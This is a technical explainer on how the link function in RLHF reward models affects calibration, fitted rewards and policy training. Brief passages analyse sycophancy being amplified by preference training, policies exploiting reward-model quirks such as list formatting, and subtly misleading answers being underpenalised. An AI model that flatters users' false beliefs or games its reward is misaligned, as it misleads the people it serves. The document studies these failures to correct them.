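A reward model is calibrated if raters prefer an answer about 80% of the time when the model gives it an 80% chance of winning, and likewise for other probabilities. Developers check this on comparisons held out of training. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) reported that models trained on helpfulness comparisons were well calibrated, while those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly underconfident. A plot of observed win rates against a calibrated model's reward gaps follows the logistic curve.

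Reward models are trained by adjusting the rewards until a logistic curve fits raters' choices, so a good fit does not by itself show that raters follow a logistic link. Suppose a prompt has only two answers, and the better one wins 97.7% of the time because it is two noise standard deviations ahead in a Thurstone model. A reward model can match this exactly with a gap of 3.76, the log-odds of 97.7%. It can match any other probability between 0 and 1 in the same way, so two answers per prompt place no restriction on the link. With three answers, the gap between the best and worst must equal the sum of the two smaller gaps, so a model with the wrong link may be unable to match all three win rates.

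Sharing parameters across prompts restricts the rewards somewhat, but a calibration plot is still a weak test of the link. The best-matching logistic and normal curves differ by less than one percentage point, while the observed share in a group of 1,000 comparisons has a standard error of up to 1.6 points. Most comparisons also fall in the middle of the curve, where the choice of link matters least. For example, Raj's reward model picked the preferred answer in 64% of held-out pairs, so its average confidence would also be 64% if it were calibrated.

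If a model predicts 60% for a thousand comparisons, but the true figure is 65% for the half that pair near-identical answers and 55% for the rest, the model will look calibrated unless researchers check the two groups separately. Repeated labels for every pair among three or more answers to the same prompt would be even more informative, because they would show whether the gap between the best and worst answers equals the sum of the smaller gaps between them.

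### Which quantity raters compare

A logistic curve can have the right shape but be applied to the wrong quantity. This problem is clearest when raters watch short clips of an agent's behaviour, such as a simulated vehicle driving towards a destination. The usual model assumes that people compare the total reward collected in each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, proposed instead that people compare regret, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best available.

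Suppose a vehicle receives a reward of −1 for each step and 50 for reaching its destination. Two clips each show three steps, starting ten steps from the destination. The vehicle moves towards the destination in one clip, ending seven steps away, and in the wrong direction in the other, ending thirteen steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −3, so the usual model predicts that each has a 50% chance of being preferred.

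The best possible result from the start is 50 − 10, or 40. After the good clip, the vehicle can still achieve −3 + (50 − 7), which is also 40, so the clip's regret is zero. After the bad clip, the vehicle can achieve at most −3 + (50 − 13), or 34, so that clip's regret is 6. With a logistic link, the regret model predicts that people will prefer the good clip 99.8% of the time.

Knox and colleagues collected human preferences in a simple delivery task and found that regret predicted them better than total reward did. Rewards learned with the regret model also produced behaviour that better matched people's preferences. Both models use a difference rule and a logistic link, so the result concerns the value scale and doesn't test whether the logistic curve is right.

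The quantity that raters compare can also change. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to make raters' choices match whichever preference model a developer had assumed. They showed raters the calculated total reward or regret of each clip, trained them to follow one of the models, or changed the wording of the question. All three approaches had significant effects.

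Developers can therefore prepare raters to fit a model instead of looking for a model that fits the raters. Showing people the calculated quantity requires knowing the reward, so it is impractical when the reward is what the developer wants to learn. Developers can still train raters on a task with known rewards or ask a clearer question. But the experiments tested which quantity people compare in a simple task. Raters of chatbot answers may be harder to train, because nobody can calculate the correct total reward or regret of an essay. The results also suggest that a link estimated under one set of instructions may not hold under another, much as the examples in Birnbaum's experiments changed the "ratios" that people reported.

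## How a wrong link distorts a reward model

Even if a developer knows the exact win rate for every pair of answers and can give each answer its own reward, a Bradley–Terry fit can mislead them in three ways. The rewards may reproduce every win rate but lie on a different scale from the value that matters. The raters may follow a curve other than the logistic one. Or no single scale may fit their choices at all. More data would not remove any of these errors, and some uses of the reward are more vulnerable to them than others.

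### The wrong value scale

Take three answers to one prompt, worth 9, 4 and 1, and raters who follow the ratio rule v_i / (v_i + v_j). The Bradley–Terry model fits their choices perfectly with rewards of 2.197, 1.386 and 0, which are the logarithms of the values. The rewards put the answers in the right order, but averaging them can give the wrong result:

| Policy | Average value | Average reward |
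|---|---|---|
| Always gives the answer worth 4 | 4 | 1.386 |
| Gives the answers worth 9 and 1 equally often | 5 | 1.099 |

A developer who compares average rewards will prefer the safe policy, although the risky one has the higher average value.

The logarithm also changes what training produces. Since exp(ln v / β) is v^(1/β), the KL-regularised policy becomes

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · v(y)^(1/β) / Z(x)

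Training multiplies each answer's probability by its value when β = 1, or by the square of its value when β = 0.5, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. The next table compares training on ln v at β = 1 to training on v, using a penalty chosen to give the same KL divergence from the reference model. It assumes that the reference model gives the three answers equally often.

| Answer's value | Reference model | Trained on ln v | Trained on v |
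|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 33.3% | 64.3% | 68.0% |
| 4 | 33.3% | 28.6% | 21.3% |
| 1 | 33.3% | 7.1% | 10.7% |
| Average value | 4.67 | 7.00 | 7.08 |

In this example the logarithm lowers the average value by only about 1%. Its main effect is that the policy gives both the best and the worst answer less often.

This is a distortion only if v is what the developer should maximise. If each further improvement matters less than the one before, ln v may be the better target, and the developer can't tell from the choices which is right. Some people would want the logarithm for fairness. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) compares an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but Nash welfare, which multiplies people's values together, favours the first. Averaging the logarithms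 of the values gives the same ranking as multiplying the values.

A perfect fit can also hide a more harmful error. Xing points out that if raters consistently like, say, concise answers or a familiar format, the Bradley–Terry model can absorb that preference as a bonus in each answer's reward. Suppose an accurate answer deserves a score of 2 and a less accurate one deserves 1.5, but raters like the second answer's format enough to raise its reward to 2.5. The less accurate answer then wins 62% of the comparisons. All the log-odds still add up correctly, but this bonus, unlike the logarithm, puts the answers in the wrong order.

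### The wrong curve

Three answers, A, B and C, equally spaced in value, are enough to test whether raters follow the logistic curve that the Bradley–Terry model assumes. In that model, log-odds add, so the log-odds of choosing A over C must be twice those of choosing A over B. The table compares raters who follow the logistic curve, raters who follow a normal curve, and raters who follow the logistic curve but sometimes answer at random.

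| How raters choose | A over B, and B over C | A over C | Log-odds, A over B | Log-odds, A over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve, gaps of 1.67 | 84.2% | 96.6% | 1.67 | 3.34 |
| Normal curve, gaps of 1 | 84.1% | 97.7% | 1.67 | 3.76 |
| Logistic curve, gaps of 2, 10% random answers | 84.3% | 93.4% | 1.68 | 2.65 |

For the normal curve, the gaps are in standard deviations of the noise difference. The win rates between neighbours are almost the same in all three rows, so a researcher has to compare A with C to tell the curves apart. The log-odds for that pair are more than double the neighbours' under the normal curve and less than double when some answers are random. A researcher would need about 250 answers per pair to detect the departure from double at two standard errors for the random answers, and about 1,300 for the normal curve.

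When log-odds don't add, no set of rewards can match the log-odds for every pair, so the fitted rewards depend on which pairs the raters saw. The table gives the fitted reward gap between A and C.

| Pairs that raters compared | Normal curve | 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Only A with B and B with C | 3.34 | 3.36 |
| All three pairs equally often | 3.46 | 3.05 |
| Almost only A with C | 3.76 | 2.65 |

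With 10% random answers, β = 1 and a reference model that gives A and C equally often, the trained policy would give A about 29 times as often as C in the first case and 14 times as often in the last. The raters' preferences are identical in both cases, so this difference comes only from the developer's choice of pairs.

Such sensitivity to sampling doesn't prove that the link is wrong. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example in which direct preference optimisation receives unlimited data from a true Bradley–Terry model and still learns a reward that depends on how often each pair appears. This happens because the language model has too little capacity to represent the right reward. Researchers should therefore check additivity on observed win rates rather than on a trained model's rewards.

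Random answers also limit how large a gap the model can learn from a direct comparison. If 10% of answers are random, the better answer never wins more than 95% of the time, so the fitted gap can't exceed ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. A true gap of 4 is fitted as 2.65, and a true gap of 8 as 2.94. With 2% random answers, the limit is 4.60. A fitted gap can exceed this limit if the model adds up several smaller gaps, as in the first row of the last table, where it is 3.36. Random answers therefore shrink large gaps proportionally more than small ones, and the amount depends on which pairs are compared.

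The curve can even decide which of two groups of answers has the higher average reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study answers that agree with a user's false belief and answers that correct it. They prove that agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still have the lower average reward, because a few heavy losses outweigh many narrow wins. How heavy those losses are depends on the curve. Say that 90% of the agreeing answers beat a correcting answer 60% of the time, while the other 10% win only 2% of the time. The average reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers is then

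- logistic curve: 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 3.892 = −0.024
- normal curve: 0.9 × 0.253 − 0.1 × 2.054 = +0.023

If raters only compare agreeing answers with correcting ones, both curves fit these win rates exactly but give different groups the higher average reward. Shapira and colleagues show that very light training makes the group with the higher average reward more common. In this example, the difference between the curves would affect training only if the KL penalty were extremely heavy. At β = 1, training with either curve makes agreeing answers more common.

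### When no single scale fits

A failure of additivity can mean that the curve is wrong or that no single scale exists. Several sets of three answers can tell these apart. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, note that under any difference rule, two win rates determine the third:

P(i over j) = F( F⁻¹(P(i over k)) + F⁻¹(P(k over j)) )

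Here F⁻¹ turns a probability back into a gap between scores. Suppose that in two sets of three answers, A beats B 84% of the time and B beats C 84% of the time. If A beats C 98% of the time in one set and 93% in the other, no link function can fit both sets. If A's win rate over C is always the same when the other two rates are the same, a different link function may solve the problem.

Xing's worked example shows how much harm this error can do. Answers A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0, but raters notice the difference between B and C far more easily than the difference between A and B or between A and C. The percentages below are for one of the settings in which Xing confirms the result, with raters comparing all three pairs equally often.

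| Pair | Raters' choices | Fitted Bradley–Terry model |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 88% | 75% |

The majority is right about every pair, but the model ranks B above A.

Halpern and colleagues explain such reversals. When both answers in each pair are drawn from the same pool and each answer can have its own reward, the Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their average win rate against the pool. This is the Borda rule, an old voting method. In Xing's example, A wins 60% of its comparisons with the other two answers and B wins 64%, because B does so well against C.

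A therefore ranks first if C makes up less than about 26% of the pool, and B ranks first if C makes up more. A language model that paraphrases the worst answer many times could change which answer looks best. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-copies, but someone has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as near-copies.

Shapira and colleagues constructed a case in which the fitted rewards have the opposite sign to a summary of the preferences behind them. Two answers, a and b, agree with the user's false belief, and two others, c and d, correct it. The reference model gives them 10%, 50%, 30% and 10% of the time. The raters' preferences are:

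| Pair | Raters' choices | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| a over c | 41.4% | −0.35 |
| a over d | 12.6% | −1.94 |
| b over c | 35.6% | −0.59 |
| b over d | 98.0% | 3.89 |
| a over b | 49.1% | −0.04 |
| c over d | 5.6% | −2.82 |

The preference statistic is the average log-odds of an agreeing answer being chosen over a correcting one, weighted by how often the reference model produces each. It is +0.316, which appears to favour agreement. If the choices followed the Bradley–Terry model, the average reward gap would equal this figure. But the best fit gives agreeing answers an average reward 0.066 lower than correcting ones. Training with β = 1 would reduce the share of agreeing answers from 60% to about 58%.

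The cause is a cycle in which b beats d, d beats c, and c beats b. A single scale can't represent both b's near-certain win over d and d's near-certain win over c, so the model lowers the probability of both. It predicts that b beats d only 58% of the time.

With the same weights, agreeing answers win only 48% of their comparisons with correcting ones, so we can't conclude that the raters favour agreement and the model has simply reversed their wishes. The statistic is positive because one pair has very large log-odds. When no single scale fits, the average win rate and the average log-odds can point in opposite directions, and the raters' choices alone don't determine which a developer should follow.

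Shapira and colleagues also prove a condition under which the reversal can't happen. If the model's average error in predicting comparisons between agreeing and correcting answers is ε, and all the actual and predicted win rates for those pairs lie between δ and 1 − δ, then a statistic above ε / (δ(1 − δ)) guarantees a positive reward gap. For a statistic of 0.316, the guarantee requires an average error below 2.8 percentage points if win rates lie between 10% and 90%, and below 0.6 points if they lie between 2% and 98%. In the counterexample the average error is about 17 points, so a developer who checked the model's predictions pair by pair would see that something was wrong.

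Another error matters more for safety but may be harder to detect. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the answers are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is hidden, as when a fluent answer is subtly misleading. If the true gap is 4 but raters detect only a tenth of it, the honest answer wins 60% of the time and the fitted gap is 0.4. With β = 1, the policy then prefers the honest answer by a factor of 1.5 instead of 55. Xing proves that it is impossible to tell from choices alone whether a difference is small or is large but overlooked by raters. Additivity fails only if the share of the difference that raters overlook varies between pairs.

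### Rewards near certainty

All three errors are worst for pairs in which one answer almost always wins, because the logistic curve is nearly flat there. Raising the win rate from 50% to 50.9% adds 0.04 to the log-odds, while an equal increase from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31.

A developer would struggle to measure that second step. An answer with a true win rate of 99% loses on average once in 100 comparisons. In 37% of samples that size it doesn't lose at all, and the gap that best fits the data is then infinite.

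*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) considers two answers that beat a reference answer 99% and 99.9% of the time. With a logistic curve and a penalty weight of 1, training multiplies the frequency of the second answer relative to the first by about 10, though a person might hardly notice the difference between them. That factor depends heavily on the curve. With a normal curve, rescaled to match the logistic slope at 50%, it would be about 3.4. If raters follow the logistic curve but 2% of their answers are random, the observed win rates are 98.0% and 98.9%, and the factor falls to 1.8.

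Errors near certainty can also spread to other pairs. In an example from Xu and Kankanhalli, the data say that answer i beats answer k 99% of the time and that k beats answer j 2% of the time. Together these imply that i beats j 67% of the time. Now suppose that two training runs learn slightly different figures for i over k:

| Learned win rate, i over k | Implied win rate, i over j |
|---|---|
| 98.01% | 50% |
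| 99% | 67% |
| 99.99% | 99.5% |

Xu and Kankanhalli print 96% for the last case, but their formula gives 99.5%. Either way, a change of two percentage points in one pair's probability moves the model's prediction for another pair from a tie to near certainty. They prove that this sensitivity has no upper limit for any smooth, symmetric link that rises from 0 to 1, so replacing the logistic curve with the normal one would not remove it. Direct comparisons of i with j would reduce the problem, because the result would no longer have to be inferred from two near-certain pairs.

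Later work looked at the extreme case in which every preference in the data appears certain, which is common because most pairs have only one label. A larger reward gap always lowers the loss for a correctly predicted pair, from 0.0067 at a gap of 5 to 0.00005 at 10. *Mind the Gap* (2026) shows that on a finite dataset without contradictions, a sufficiently flexible model can produce arbitrarily large gaps. The paper treats this as an advantage of the method, because its guarantee that the model will rank answers correctly requires a minimum gap.

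Unlimited reward gaps are a problem for KL-regularised training. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) discusses mathematical problems where one solution is right and the other wrong. If the preference for the right solution is certain, the reward gap must be infinite, which drives the probability of the wrong solution to zero however large β is. The KL penalty, which is meant to keep the policy near the reference model, then has no effect on that solution. Right and wrong solutions often share much of their text, so pushing the wrong one down this hard can make the model worse overall.

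Real training runs stop before reward gaps become infinite, and sharing parameters across prompts also limits the gaps. But the size of a gap then depends partly on how long the developer trained the model, as well as on how strongly raters preferred one answer.

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to stop rewarding improvements that hardly matter. They replace the reward r with

u = ln σ( r − r_ref )

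where r_ref is the reward of an answer that is already good enough. Far below that level, u rises almost in step with r, and far above it, u levels off. In their example, the factor of 10 becomes 1.01. In experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness, policies trained on u did better than policies trained on r at every distance from the reference model. They also relied less on tricks that the reward model overvalued, such as formatting answers as lists or telling users to consult a professional.

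These results show that the shape of the reward scale matters in practice, but not that the logistic link was wrong, because flattening high rewards also protects against other flaws in a reward model. The choice of r_ref also mattered. For helpfulness, using the same constant for every prompt gave worse results than no transformation.

### Which uses of the reward survive

Best-of-n sampling with a single reward model is the safest use, because it depends only on the order of the rewards, which stays the same when ln v replaces v. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, call correct ranking "order consistency" and argue that a reward model with this property doesn't need accurate probabilities for such uses.

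A wrong curve is usually harmless to best-of-n too, but this depends on which pairs raters compare. If a single scale exists, a better answer has a higher win rate against every opponent. By the result that Halpern and colleagues describe, the model therefore ranks all the answers correctly when they face the same pool of opponents. It can misrank them when their opponents differ. Suppose raters follow the normal curve and compare answer A directly with answer X, which is 2 units worse. They never compare answer D with A or X, but they find that D is 1.05 units better than Y, and Y 1.05 units better than X. D is the best answer, 2.1 units above X. But the Bradley–Terry model puts A 3.76 above X and D only 3.52 above it, because the log-odds of two medium gaps add up to less than the log-odds of one large gap.

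Best-of-n can return the worse of two answers when no single scale fits the judgments. In Xing's example, it would return B whenever both A and B were among the sampled answers, although A is better and most raters prefer it.

Averages are less robust than rankings. The safe and risky policies show that an average can change when only the scale is wrong. Averaging over people adds another problem, even if each person follows the logistic curve. Halpern and colleagues explain that with any curved link, two populations can produce the same win rates and still differ in average value. For example, if 54% of people favour an answer by 2 and 46% oppose it by 2.88, the answer wins 50% of its comparisons. The fitted gap is zero, as it would be if nobody cared. But the average gap is −0.25, so people are worse off on average with that answer.

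Adding several rewards together is risky for the same reason, because a sum depends on the sizes of the gaps. Wang and colleagues compare two answers on two qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, using the percentage of the time each answer beats a reference answer.

| Answer | First quality | Second quality | Sum of logistic rewards | Sum of normal rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 90% | 90% | 4.39 | 2.56 |
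| Lopsided | 45% | 99% | 4.39 | 2.20 |

The answers' summed rewards tie exactly under the logistic curve, but the balanced answer has the higher sum under the normal curve. The order of the answers on each quality is the same under both curves, so the choice of curve affects best-of-n only when it selects on the sum rather than on a single quality.

Wang and colleagues' transformed rewards also favour the balanced answer, by a factor of about 1.8 after training. In their experiments, summing transformed rewards worked better than a weighted sum of raw ones, for both best-of-n and KL-regularised training. They counted an answer as a success only if it beat the typical answer on both qualities, which is what the transformation was designed to achieve. A developer willing to trade one quality against the other might judge the results differently.

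Adding a constant to the rewards of all answers to a prompt has no effect on KL-regularised training. Multiplying rewards by a constant also has no effect if the developer multiplies β by the same number, but the constant must be the same for every prompt. If raters are very consistent on mathematics and erratic on poetry, the same difference in value might become a reward gap of 2 for a proof and 0.5 for a poem. With β = 1, training would then multiply the better answer's frequency relative to the worse one by 7.4 for the proof and 1.6 for the poem, and no single β would make these factors equal.

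A curved distortion is worse, because training puts exponentially more weight on the highest rewards. In an example adapted from Shapira and colleagues, half of the reference model's answers agree with the user and have a reward of 1. The other half correct the user, and 99% of those have a reward of 0. If the remaining 1% have a reward of 10, training with β = 1 reduces the share of agreeing answers from 50% to 1%. If they have a reward of 5, the share rises to 52% instead. The answers are in the same order in both cases, and only the reward of the few highest-rated answers differs. Raters' choices reveal the least about the scale at that end.

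## Learning from comparisons without fixing the link

Developers don't have to assume that raters follow a logistic curve. They can estimate the curve and the scores from the same comparisons, or train on something that depends less on the curve, such as which of two policies wins more often.

### Fitting the scores and the curve in turn

*Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) introduces a model fitted in two alternating steps. The first step fits the scores while holding the curve fixed, starting with the logistic curve. The second holds the scores fixed and finds the best-fitting curve that never falls as the gap between scores grows.

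Suppose raters compare four answers, A, B, C and D, with 100 comparisons per pair. An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit gives them scores of 2.19, 1.20, 0.91 and 0. The table shows the next step.

| Pair | Score gap | Raters' choices | Logistic curve | New curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B over C | 0.29 | 48% | 57% | 50% |
| C over D | 0.91 | 64% | 71% | 64% |
| A over B | 0.99 | 70% | 73% | 70% |
| B over D | 1.20 | 83% | 77% | 81.5% |
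| A over C | 1.28 | 80% | 78% | 81.5% |
| A over D | 2.19 | 91% | 90% | 91% |

The new curve matches the raters' choice rates wherever those rates rise with the score gap. B beats D in 83% of comparisons and A beats C in only 80%, although the gap between B and D is smaller, so the procedure replaces both rates with their average. It also averages the rates for B and C to 50%, because C beats B in 52% of comparisons at a gap of −0.29, while B beats C in 48% at a gap of +0.29. Straight lines join the points. The next round adjusts the scores to fit the new curve, then refits the curve.

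The new curve predicts a tie between B and C, even though their scores differ. Yamasaki therefore ranks options by their average predicted win rate. B averages 54% against the other three answers and C averages 44%, so B still ranks higher.

In this example, the average error falls from 4.7 percentage points to 0.8. But each observed share has a standard error of 3 to 5 points, so much of the improvement could come from fitting chance variation. Yamasaki found this kind of overfitting in simulations with 25 to 400 players and 1, 5 or 25 matches per pair. The true curve had such heavy tails that the weaker player won 10% of matches at a gap of 3. Fitting the curve once usually gave the best predictions for new pairs, and too many rounds of fitting made them worse. Yamasaki suggests choosing the number of rounds by testing on held-out data.

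The flexible curve helped most when data were either plentiful or very scarce. It corrected the wrong link when data were plentiful, and when they were scarce it probably helped because the ordinary model had fitted extreme scores to a few results, which can happen even if the link is right. Better predictions from a flexible curve therefore don't prove that the logistic curve was wrong. In real football and baseball results, predictions improved only when the training data were scarce. The improvement was more widespread in tennis, and Yamasaki thinks a wrong link might be the reason.

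### Treating the policy as the score

Yamasaki's model needs a separate score for each option, but raters of chatbot answers rarely see the same answer twice. Kallus instead derives the scores from the language model being trained. Taking logarithms of the formula for the KL-regularised policy and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β · ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β · ln Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when a rater compares two of them. Let t be the difference between the two answers' log ratios:

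t = ln( π(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x) ) − ln( π(y₀ | x) / π_ref(y₀ | x) )

The reward gap is then β · t, and

P(y₁ over y₀) = F(β · t) = G(t)

where G is an unknown rising curve that includes the effect of β. Statisticians call this a single-index model, because the prompt and the two answers affect the choice only through one number, t. For example, if the reference model gives each of two answers 10% of the time and the policy gives them 20% and 5% of the time, then t is ln 2 − ln 0.5, or 1.39. Every other pair with an index of 1.39 must have the same win rate. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same index but assumes that G is logistic.

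Choices don't determine the unit of the scores, but Kallus avoids this problem by fixing how far the policy may move from the reference model. After training, the developer adjusts β until the average KL divergence equals a chosen budget. Doubling every score would double β and leave the policy unchanged.

Kallus's guarantees assume that the language model can represent the ideal policy exactly. If it can't, different training methods may produce different approximations, none of which is guaranteed to be close to the ideal.

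### Three ways to handle the unknown curve

Kallus's first method profiles the link. For each candidate policy, it finds the rising curve that makes the raters' choices most likely, using the same averaging procedure as Yamasaki. It then selects the policy whose curve fits the choices best. With enough data this finds the right policy, but Kallus doesn't prove how quickly. A small change in the policy can also change the fitted curve abruptly, which makes training difficult.

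The second method, orthogonalising the link, uses a smooth curve instead. To predict one comparison, it averages the outcomes of other comparisons with a similar index, giving the closest ones the most weight. The average leaves out the comparison being predicted, so the prediction can't copy the answer. "Orthogonal" means that small errors in the curve have a second-order effect on the policy, so halving the curve's error cuts its effect to about a quarter. But the method can't distinguish an index from its negative, and training on the negative would teach the model to give the worst answers. Kallus fixes the sign afterwards by checking whether the index is positively correlated with the raters' choices.

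The third method ranks pairs of comparisons instead of estimating a curve. For each comparison i, let s_i be the index of the chosen answer over the rejected one. DPO's loss for that comparison, with the scaling absorbed into s_i, is ln(1 + exp(−s_i)). The ranking method takes two comparisons at a time and requires s_i + s_j to be positive. If the policy predicts one choice correctly with an index of 3 and another wrongly with an index of −1, the sum is 2 and the requirement holds. If the correct prediction has an index of only 0.5, the sum is −0.5 and the requirement fails. The policy should therefore be wrong only where its index is small in magnitude. If the link is symmetric, this gives information about the sizes of gaps without specifying a curve.

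A count of failures gives a training algorithm no useful gradient, so in practice Kallus uses the loss ln(1 + exp(−(s_i + s_j))). This loss reintroduces a logistic curve, and the guarantee for the exact method does not directly apply to the practical version.

The guarantees also differ in strength. In one case with a complex set of possible policies, halving the guaranteed error takes about 16 times as many comparisons with the orthogonalised method and about 4,000 times as many with exact ranking.

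### Tests with simulated raters

Kallus tested the methods on simulated choices among 10 actions, with 1,000 preference pairs in each of 1,000 repeats. The raters followed an equal mixture of two logistic curves, shifted in opposite directions by an amount s:

F(u) = 0.5 · σ(4(u − s)) + 0.5 · σ(4(u + s))

| Gap, u | Better option wins, s = 0 | Better option wins, s = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 51% |
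| 1 | 98% | 56% |
| 1.5 | 99.8% | 75% |
| 2 | 99.97% | 94% |

With s = 1.5, the raters are close to guessing until the gap exceeds 1, and then they quickly become accurate. Pooling could produce this curve if half of the raters had a bias of 1.5 towards whichever answer came first and the other half had an equal bias towards the second.

All the methods did well when the curve was logistic. As s increased, DPO and the ranking method earned less reward, although small shifts had little effect on the ranking method. The profiled method's results stayed roughly level. The orthogonalised method earned the most reward at every value of s.

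The second experiment used a real language model, Qwen3-0.6B, but still no human raters. For each of 5,000 prompts, the model wrote two answers. A reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scored them, and Kallus simulated a choice from the difference in scores using the same family of curves. The same reward model also scored the trained policies. The methods performed similarly with the logistic curve, and DPO again fell behind as the curve departed from it. This time, the ranking method was the most stable of the three, while the other two were noisy. Because the experiment had only four repeats, Kallus advises reading these results qualitatively.

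The experiments show that a badly wrong link can harm DPO and that the harm is partly avoidable, but not how much a developer would gain with human raters, whose curve may be much closer to logistic than the one with s = 1.5.

### Following the majority

Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, use even less of the information in each choice. Their algorithm improves a policy by trial and error:

1. Change all the policy's parameters slightly in a random direction.
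2. Generate behaviour from the old and new versions, and ask raters which is better.
3. Take a majority vote over several such comparisons.
4. Move the parameters in the random direction if the new version won, or in the opposite direction if it lost.

The algorithm uses the vote only to determine which version has the higher average reward, so it needs no estimate of the size of the gap or the shape of the curve. The curve must still rise with the reward gap and treat the two options symmetrically.

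Zhang and Ying tested the algorithm on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, with one comparison per update. The simulated raters followed either a logistic curve or a linear one, in which the chance of winning rises in a straight line until it reaches 100%. Zhang and Ying's earlier algorithm, ZPG, estimates the size of the gap by assuming a logistic curve. The table gives the average reward of the final policies over 50 runs.

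| Algorithm | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |

Using only the sign lowered performance only a little when the logistic assumption was right and improved it when the assumption was wrong, although the uncertainty intervals for Hopper with the linear curve overlap slightly. The link mattered less than the choice of algorithm, since ZPG with the wrong link did far better than DPO with the right one.

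The algorithm's main disadvantage is that it needs new comparisons. It can't learn from an existing dataset, because raters have to compare each version of the policy with its altered copy. The two are nearly the same, so votes are often close. If the better version wins 52% of comparisons, taking the majority of about 100 votes picks it only two times in three, and picking it 98% of the time takes about 2,500 votes. The bound on the final error also grows with the square root of the number of parameters. The robots' policies were small networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, so the results may not carry over to a language model with billions of parameters.

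### Optimising the chance of winning

A developer could also train the policy to win comparisons without estimating a latent value. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) describe a family of such objectives in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. The policy's answers are compared with answers from a fixed policy, and training maximises the average of Ψ(p), minus the usual KL penalty, where p is the probability that the trained policy's answer wins and Ψ is a non-decreasing function that the developer chooses.

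If Ψ is the log-odds and the Bradley–Terry model holds, this is the standard training objective. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues instead propose identity preference optimisation (IPO), which sets Ψ(p) = p, so that an answer's reward is its average win rate. Raising a win rate from 99% to 99.9% then adds 0.009 to the reward, whereas it would add 2.31 if the reward were the log-odds.

IPO also keeps the KL penalty effective when the data contain unanimous choices. Suppose 80% of raters prefer one answer to another, but only three have compared them. There is a 51% chance that all three prefer the better answer. If they do, DPO's best fit gives the other answer zero probability, however large β is. If these are the only two answers and the opponent gives them equally often, IPO's estimated average win rates are 75% and 25%. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the ratio of the better answer's frequency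 to the other's by exp(0.5/0.1), or about 148. This change is large for three labels, but it is finite, and a larger β would reduce it.

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, give a further argument for win rates. They set two requirements for any measure of a policy's quality. For a single prompt, answer and opposing answer, the measure must rise with the probability p that the policy's answer wins. For mixtures of prompts or answers, it must be an average weighted by how often each occurs. They prove that only averages of h(p), where h is an increasing function, satisfy both requirements.

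The proof doesn't determine h, which plays the same role as Ψ, and the choice of h can change which of two policies ranks higher. Suppose one policy's answers all win 70% of the time against a fixed opponent, while half of another policy's answers win 99% of the time and the rest win 30%.

| Policy | Average win rate | Average log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 70% | 0.85 |
| Uneven | 64.5% | 1.87 |

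The steady policy wins more often, but the uneven policy has the higher average reward if the Bradley–Terry model holds. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) point out in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that maximising reward can conflict with maximising the chance of winning even when that model fits perfectly. So a developer who trains on win rates avoids assuming a link but still has to decide how much a near-certain win is worth.

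Optimisation problems can matter more than the choice of h. Zhang and Ranganath trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters using three versions of h and several penalty weights. A judge model supplied the preferences. On one dataset, the trained models' win rates against the original ranged from 34% to 70%, and no version of h was consistently best. How well a training run had reduced its own loss predicted its win rate better than h or the penalty weight did.

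### Dropping the score altogether

With a fixed opponent, each answer still has a single score, its average win rate. Munos and colleagues instead train a preference model that takes two answers at once and predicts which one people prefer. Such a model can represent cycles and pairs of unequal difficulty. They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons with every other policy.

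In one example, one type of person prefers Y to X, another prefers X to Z, and a third prefers Z to Y. Each type is indifferent between the options in the other two pairs. If the first type makes up 31.3% of the population and the others 34.3% each, the majority preferences form a cycle. The equilibrium gives X and Y 34.3% of the time each, and Z 31.3%. A policy that maximised a Bradley–Terry reward would always give X, because its reward is slightly higher than the others. This contrast depends on training without a KL penalty. With a penalty weight of β = 1, the fitted rewards would make X only about 4% more frequent relative to Y than in the reference model.

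Abandoning scores has drawbacks. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that when no answer beats all the others, a Nash policy must choose at random, so two users with the same question may receive different answers by design. The developer also loses a reward that can rank any set of answers, and learns nothing about how much better one answer is than another. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) proposes another method that works directly on pairwise preferences, representing them as a weighted network instead of a scalar reward.

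### What a flexible curve still assumes

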